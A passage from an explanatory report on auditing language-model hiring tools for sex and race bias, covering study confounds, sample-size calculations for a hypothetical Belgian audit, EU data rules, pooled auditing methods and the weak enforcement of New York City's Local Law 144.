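The age of the model explains some of the difference. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points and White applicants by 2.12. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured either group. Among these newer models, the largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The researchers suspect that changes in how companies fine-tune their models caused the reversal, but they didn't test this.

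Results also depend on which output is measured. A model can select more women for interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, so a gap in women's favour on one measure doesn't rule out a gap against them on the other.

The cues also differ. Keita and colleagues used 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions for two sexes and six ethnic groups. In one example, the résumé described "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Their work histories were identical, but an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more.

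To separate the two influences, the researchers paired each set of phrases with both the male and the female name, title and pronouns in 300 of the résumés. The masculine phrases raised the estimate for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent. When the model was told to act as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, but had no clear effect for GPT-4o-mini. When it was told to act as a senior HR expert with fairness training, they had a clear effect only for Llama. The figures of 0.98 to 2.82 percent therefore overstate how much a model's estimate depends on the applicant's sex alone.

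Finally, studies differ in how much context they give the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave each model the employer's name and the job's title and location, but no description of the company's culture. They would have missed any bias that appears only when a prompt includes such a description.

### Names, order and chance

A name is imperfect evidence of ethnicity. It also suggests education, income and citizenship, so a tester who changes Emily to Lakisha may also be changing the applicant's apparent social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 American first names from lists based on voter registrations and mortgage records, and treats its labels as describing what a name signals, not the person who has it. A European auditor would need different lists, since American names reveal little about how a model treats a Turkish applicant in Germany.

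Some ethnic groups are also easier to signal than others. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group signalled in each of the study's résumés. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American ones only 48 percent of the time and the White ones 8 percent, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White applicants in this experiment therefore partly means comparing applicants whose ethnicity the models could identify with applicants whose ethnicity they usually couldn't.

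A résumé can still signal race after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, and models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

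When a model compares applicants side by side, the order in which they are listed can affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that ties and order preferences had effects about as large as the demographic differences under study. A tester can reduce this error by showing the model every set of applicants in several orders.

Models also change their answers by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff. Altering identity details changed 5.41 percent of Claude 4 Sonnet's results, while rerunning the same input changed 1.33 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88 and 9.00 percent. Without the repeat runs, DeepSeek-R1 would have seemed twice as unfair as Claude, although most of its changes were probably random.

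### Scorers, combined groups, languages and faulty data

Automatic scorers have their own biases. Truong and colleagues cite research in which toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. If a chatbot answered users in their own dialect, such a scorer could rate the chatbot's replies to a minority group as more toxic even though they were just as polite.

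Testing one characteristic at a time can hide how a model treats people with a particular combination of characteristics. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and others in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. A test of sex alone would have missed the penalty for Black men. The direction of bias also varies between combinations. Boufaied and colleagues found that models were more accurate on BBQ items about race and social class when the right answer fitted the stereotype, but on items about race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate when it didn't. Averaging the two sets of results could hide both effects.

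*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most fairness datasets are only in English. BBQ has versions for Chinese, Korean, Basque and Indian languages, but translation alone isn't enough. In French or Spanish, changing a nurse's sex also changes articles and adjectives, so it is harder to change only one cue. The relevant groups also differ. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence from India, where one study found that models shortlist names from dominant castes more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

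Some datasets contain plain mistakes. Truong and colleagues mention typos, missing words, sentence pairs that differ in more than one way, and groups that aren't comparable. For example, a pair that replaces "Muslim" with "Norwegian" compares a religion with a nationality, so a difference in the model's answers would be hard to interpret. Datasets written by volunteers or paid workers can also reflect the writers' views about which stereotypes matter.

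### Whether fixing the task makes results stable

One could accept these findings and still argue that fairness can be measured reliably. An employer uses a hiring tool for one task, with one system prompt and one answer format. On this view, how the underlying model writes stories about Muslim engineers is irrelevant, and it is unsurprising that stories and HR memos give different results, since they are different tasks.

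There is good evidence for this view. Gao, Jiang and Yan used one prompt at a temperature of zero, and a stricter analysis that allowed for similarities between applications to the same job changed none of their main conclusions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested anonymised résumés, reports very little variation between repeated runs at that temperature. Keita and colleagues analysed their salary data in 48 ways, and men's estimates were higher every time, for every model and ethnic group. Men also had the higher average estimate whether the prompt said to consider the whole profile, the name and pronouns, or only the name, although the gap ranged from 0.4 to 4.8 percent.

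But most of these checks show that a result is repeatable, not that it would hold with a different prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan never tested other wordings. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would see less need for Fairness Cards if large studies found the same verdicts across varied prompts, settings and scorers, which a repeatable result from one prompt doesn't show.

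A hiring tool doesn't have to meet it either, as long as the auditor tests the prompt the tool actually uses. The case for stable measurement is therefore strong for a finished product but weak for a general-purpose model. Even a finished product's task can vary if the provider lets employers change the prompt. Each employer who adds a company description creates a new prompt, and in Karvonen and Marks's experiment a similar addition widened one model's gap from 2 points to 11.

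## What a fairness audit would require

Before an auditor tests a hiring tool, she has to fix the prompt and decide whose treatment she is measuring, how large a gap matters, how many applications she needs and what should happen if the tool fails. Take a tool, built on a language model, that several employers use to screen applications for customer-service jobs in Belgium. It reads applications in Dutch and French and recommends about 30 percent of applicants for interview.

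### The claim and the people it covers

The auditor can test the claim that, from January to June 2026, version 4 of the tool recommended men and women for customer-service jobs in Belgium at rates less than three percentage points apart. That claim doesn't cover other jobs, countries or versions, and she can't test the broader claim that the tool is fair.

The population affected by a hiring tool is everyone who wanted one of the jobs, which may include people whose applications never reached the tool. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, covering 2017 to 2022. Agency staff turned each vacancy into filters and keywords, searched a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picked a shortlist from the profiles it returned. Nobody recorded which candidates the search had left out. The records contain no one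 aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce, and an auditor who tested only the search software would not have noticed their absence.

The agency shortlisted men and women at statistically indistinguishable rates overall. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, it shortlisted women at 79 percent of the rate for men, and women aged 46 to 55 were also at a disadvantage. The records don't include qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they explain the differences. TalentClue's matching method is also secret, even from the agency.

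The Belgian auditor should therefore count men and women at every stage, from application to job offer, and name in advance the subgroups she will examine. If she chose them afterwards, she could pick one where a large gap had arisen by chance.

### The metric and the acceptable gap

The claim is about recommendation rates because the auditor can calculate them without knowing who would have done the job well. But if the tool recommends fewer women, the provider may reply that fewer women had relevant experience.

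*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) offers a way to investigate this without waiting for hiring results. The auditor creates some pairs of applications in which one applicant is clearly better qualified, and others in which the two differ only in something irrelevant to the job. If the tool prefers a better-qualified man to a less-qualified woman 95 percent of the time, but a better-qualified woman to a less-qualified man only 85 percent of the time, a shortage of experienced women can't explain the difference.

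EU law doesn't set an acceptable gap, so the three-point limit is a choice. The provider, the employers and an equality body should make that choice before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each will know which figure suits them.

An American auditor would probably start from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women, the ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9, so the tool passes. It would fail only if the women's rate fell below 24 percent. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

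A tool that passes the rule can still disadvantage many people. If 100,000 women apply, a gap of three percentage points means 3,000 fewer of them are recommended. The result also depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 3 and 2 percent give a ratio of 0.67 and fail, while rates of 90 and 75 percent give 0.83 and pass. In small samples, one person can decide the outcome. An employer that selects three of ten men and two of ten women fails, but selecting one more woman would bring the ratio to 1. The auditor should report the ratio, since readers will look for it, but base the verdict on the gap and its margin of error.

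### Real and invented applications

The auditor needs a random sample of the real applications from those six months. She runs each one with the employer's system prompt and company description, and checks some of the new recommendations against the originals. Real applications contain career breaks, part-time work and other things more common among women, so they can reveal indirect discrimination.

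She also needs matched pairs of invented applications, which show whether the tool reacts to sex itself. A tool could treat both applications in every pair equally and still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks.

### Data on protected attributes

An auditor comparing groups of real applicants has to know which group each applicant belongs to. In the Barcelona records, 24 percent of entries lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5 percent lacked the country of origin.

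EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the audit can compare men and women under the ordinary rules. Extending the audit to ethnic origin requires an exception.

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, supplies one for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of those systems can now use it too, as can providers and deployers of other AI, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

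- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
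- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The first condition means the auditor should try invented applications before she asks for anyone's real ethnic origin. She could justify using real data for a question that invented pairs can't answer, such as whether the tool's emphasis on flawless written Dutch excludes many more applicants of Moroccan origin.

The ban on access by other parties complicates an outside audit, and Article 4a doesn't define "other parties". The safest arrangement is for the auditor to write the analysis program and for each employer to run it and send her only the totals. She would then depend on figures that the employer could have altered, and such evidence would rate low on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. She could reduce the risk by including invented applications whose results she already knows.

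CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, notes that Article 4a removes a legal barrier but doesn't require anyone to test for bias. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. According to CMS, the EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that the word "may" in the provision covering deployers and other AI systems could make it too weak a legal basis. The final text still has "may", so an employer that relies on the provision takes some legal risk.

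### How many applications the audit needs

Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access did. The number of queries depends mostly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the tool's true rates are 30 percent for men and 27 percent for women. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 percent risk of reporting one, in either direction, if none exists. The number of applications she needs from each group is:

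n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1971) ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,550 applications per group.

Halving the gap to 1.5 points roughly quadruples the sample needed, to 14,400 per group. An auditor who wanted only to detect a breach of the four-fifths rule, with rates of 30 and 24 percent, would need about 860 per group. That sample would give her only a 28 percent chance of detecting the three-point gap.

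Finding no significant gap doesn't prove the provider's claim, because the sample may have been too small to detect one. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out a gap of three points or more. With the same 5 percent risk of error and 80 percent chance of success, this takes about 4,000 applications per group if the true rates are equal, and about 6,400 if they are one point apart.

Auditing combinations of groups takes many more applications. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, which need 35,500 applications at 3,550 each. Comparing nine of the combinations with the tenth also creates nine chances of a false alarm. If the auditor tightens each test to keep the overall risk at 5 percent, she needs about 5,900 applications per combination, or 59,000 in all. These totals assume equal numbers from each combination, but real applicants aren't evenly spread. If a combination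 makes up 2 percent of applicants, she would have to collect 177,500 applications to get 3,550 from that group.

Matched pairs reduce the number because the two applications are equally strong, so most pairs get the same decision twice. If d is the share that don't, the auditor needs roughly:

pairs = 7.85 × d ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the decisions differed in 5.8 percent of Black–White pairs for GPT-3.5 and about 15 percent for a small Llama model. The auditor could therefore detect a three-point gap with about 500 pairs for GPT-3.5 and about 1,300 for the Llama model. If the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, they would differ 41 percent of the time, and pairing would not reduce the number of decisions the auditor needs.

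The reduction in queries is even greater for combined groups. At a share of 5.8 percent, the auditor could write about 850 basic applications and make ten versions of each, which would take about 8,500 queries instead of 59,000, even with the stricter tests. But she would learn only how the tool reacts to the cues she changed, so the pairs can't replace the real applications.

### Choosing the most informative queries

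The auditor can also save queries by using the answers she already has to choose the next ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, call their method the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, or BAFA. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts whose group and correct answer she knows, and proceeds as follows:

1. She sends a small, balanced sample to the audited model and records its scores.
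2. She trains two small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce those scores approximately. She trains one to make the fairness gap across the whole pool as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. The two results are her upper and lower bounds.
3. She finds the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, and sends those to the audited model next.
4. She retrains the surrogates with the new scores and repeats the process until the bounds are close together. Her estimate is the midpoint.

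Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two tasks, scoring online comments for toxicity and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. They compared how many queries BAFA and ordinary sampling balanced by group each needed before the average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| Data and target error | BAFA | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comments, 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
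| Biographies, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries on comments is the least relevant result for hiring. The researchers had deliberately trained the model used for the comments to be unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. The biographies test used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, whose gap was only 0.02 to 0.045. In that test, BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries, but an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

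BAFA also needs the correct answer and the group for each text. For a hiring tool, the correct answer is whether the applicant was suitable, and finding that out costs far more than sending queries.

The fairness gap in these experiments also differs from the one in the Belgian claim, which concerns recommendation rates. The experimental gap measures the difference between groups in how well the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones within each group. If a hiring tool deducted ten points from every woman's score, the women's order would stay the same and this gap would not change, but fewer women would reach the cut-off. The auditor would need to adapt the method to recommendation rates and test it again before relying on it.

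### Pooling several auditors' results

Perhaps no single employer has 3,550 applications from women. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes how several auditors can combine their results without sharing applications. Each auditor sends the tool its own applications, then reports how many men and women it tested and how many of each the tool recommended. Adding up these counts gives the same gap that one auditor would find with all the applications. This would suit employers that can't share sensitive data under Article 4a, as long as the groups are large enough that the counts don't identify anyone.

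Averaging the gaps that auditors measure separately would be much less reliable. When Biswas and colleagues divided a set of comments very unevenly among 20 simulated auditors, some found a gap in the opposite direction from the true one.

But the pooled gap isn't always the right measure for a fairness audit. If women are more likely than men to apply to the employers whose applicants the tool recommends least often, the pooled figures will show a gap even if no single employer has one. The same happens when two jobs with different recommendation rates are pooled. The auditor should report both the pooled gap and the gap within each employer, because people can disagree about whether the difference between employers justifies the pooled gap.

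Auditors can also lie about their counts. In one simulation, adding two dishonest auditors to 20 honest ones made an unfair model appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore divide the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries, and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Comparing auditors with each other would not work as well, because an honest auditor with unusual applicants would also look suspicious.

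With this defence, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. When 23 percent were dishonest, the estimates were off by 2 to 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but not to determine whether a gap is above or below 3. The simulations assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if one provider has recruited them all.

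### Refusals and updates

Sometimes the tool will refuse to assess an application or give a reply that contains no recommendation. Gao, Jiang and Yan excluded such replies, which is reasonable when comparing models but can hide a disadvantage in a product. Suppose the tool assesses all of 1,000 men and recommends 300. It assesses 900 of 1,000 women, recommends 270 and refuses the rest. If the auditor drops the refusals, both rates are 30 percent. If she counts them as rejections, the women's rate is 27 percent. How she should count them depends on what happens to the applicants. If a recruiter promptly reads every refused application, the auditor should use the recruiter's decisions. Otherwise, she should count the refusals as rejections.

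The provider may replace the model soon after the audit. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's experiment, GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants but GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black ones, so an old result may not even indicate the direction of the bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes generating matched résumés automatically, because writing new sets whenever a provider retrains its model is too expensive at the usual pace of releases.

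The Belgian auditor could keep her invented pairs secret and rerun them before any change to the model, the system prompt or the cut-off takes effect. If the results changed, she would run a new test on real applications. She should repeat the full audit every year even if the software stays the same, because the applicants and the recruiters change too. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

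### The report and the remedy

Suppose the auditor tests 3,550 applications from each group and finds recommendation rates of 30 and 27 percent. Her report should give the gap as 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.1. The tool almost certainly recommends women less often, but the true gap could be above or below the agreed limit, so she can neither confirm nor refute the provider's claim.

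The provider and the employers should therefore agree before the audit what an inconclusive result would mean. Because the provider made the claim and can pay for a larger sample, it seems fair for the claim to fail until the provider can support it. The report should give the counts for every group, including refusals and people of unknown sex, along with the tool's version, the prompts, the dates, and who paid for the audit.

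The remedy depends on the cause. If the invented pairs show a gap, the tool reacts to sex itself, and the employers should stop using it until the provider has fixed it. If only the real applications show a gap, the auditor looks for the criterion responsible, which might be a penalty for career breaks. The provider then has to show that this criterion is necessary for the job or remove it. A lower cut-off for women would close the gap faster but could itself breach EU law.

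After the fix, the auditor tests the tool on new applications, since the provider may have adjusted it to the old ones. The employers still owe something to the people the tool has already rejected. No one can tell which women would have got an interview with a fairer tool, but recruiters could reread the applications of all the men and women who scored just below the cut-off.

### What happened in New York City

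Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor computes the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, she computes the share of each group that scores above the median. She then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

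Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can hide the gap that matters most, which is in who gets interviews. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

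Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The data behind the ratios were often poor. Employers may pool data with others that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator.

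In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If a tool selected 270 of 1,000 known women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown, the women's true rate is between 24.5 and 33.6 percent. By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the same group. If they resemble the known applicants, the figure falls to 28 percent.

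Most employers published neither audits nor notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

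Employers also had good reasons to keep bad results private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants sue. That threat became more concrete in June 2026, when a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but this may reflect which audits employers published more than the tools themselves.

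In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 percent of test calls about AI hiring tools went to the wrong place. The city had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city found one problem when it checked 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. The Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city struggled to identify violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has promised to adopt most of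 the recommendations. DCI sells fairness audits to employers, so it benefits if they expect stricter enforcement.

| Failure | Came from | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios based on the median hide gaps among top scorers | Metric | Using the employer's real cut-off |
| Auditors may leave out groups below 2 percent of the data | Metric | Larger samples or matched pairs |
| Missing and pooled data make ratios hard to interpret | Metric | Upper and lower bounds, and separate figures for each employer |
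| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | Scope | A public register of all screening tools, including exempt ones |
| Audits ignore age and disability | Scope | A longer list of protected attributes |
| Publishing a bad result is riskier than publishing none | Enforcement | Higher fines, and audits sent directly to the city |
| The city relies on complaints from people who don't know a tool assessed them | Enforcement | Regular inspections |

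The failures of scope and enforcement did more damage, because a better metric would have improved the 18 audits the students found but given applicants no information about the other 373 employers.

The EU's rules could run into a similar problem. The AI Act exempts some systems on its list of sensitive uses if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, and CMS gives the example of sorting applications before a person evaluates them. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and since the July 2026 amendment it no longer has to publish its reasons. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which should exclude most tools that score applicants, but providers may dispute what counts as profiling. Unlike New York's employers, a provider that claims the exemption has to register its system in an EU database, so outsiders will at least know which systems to ask about.
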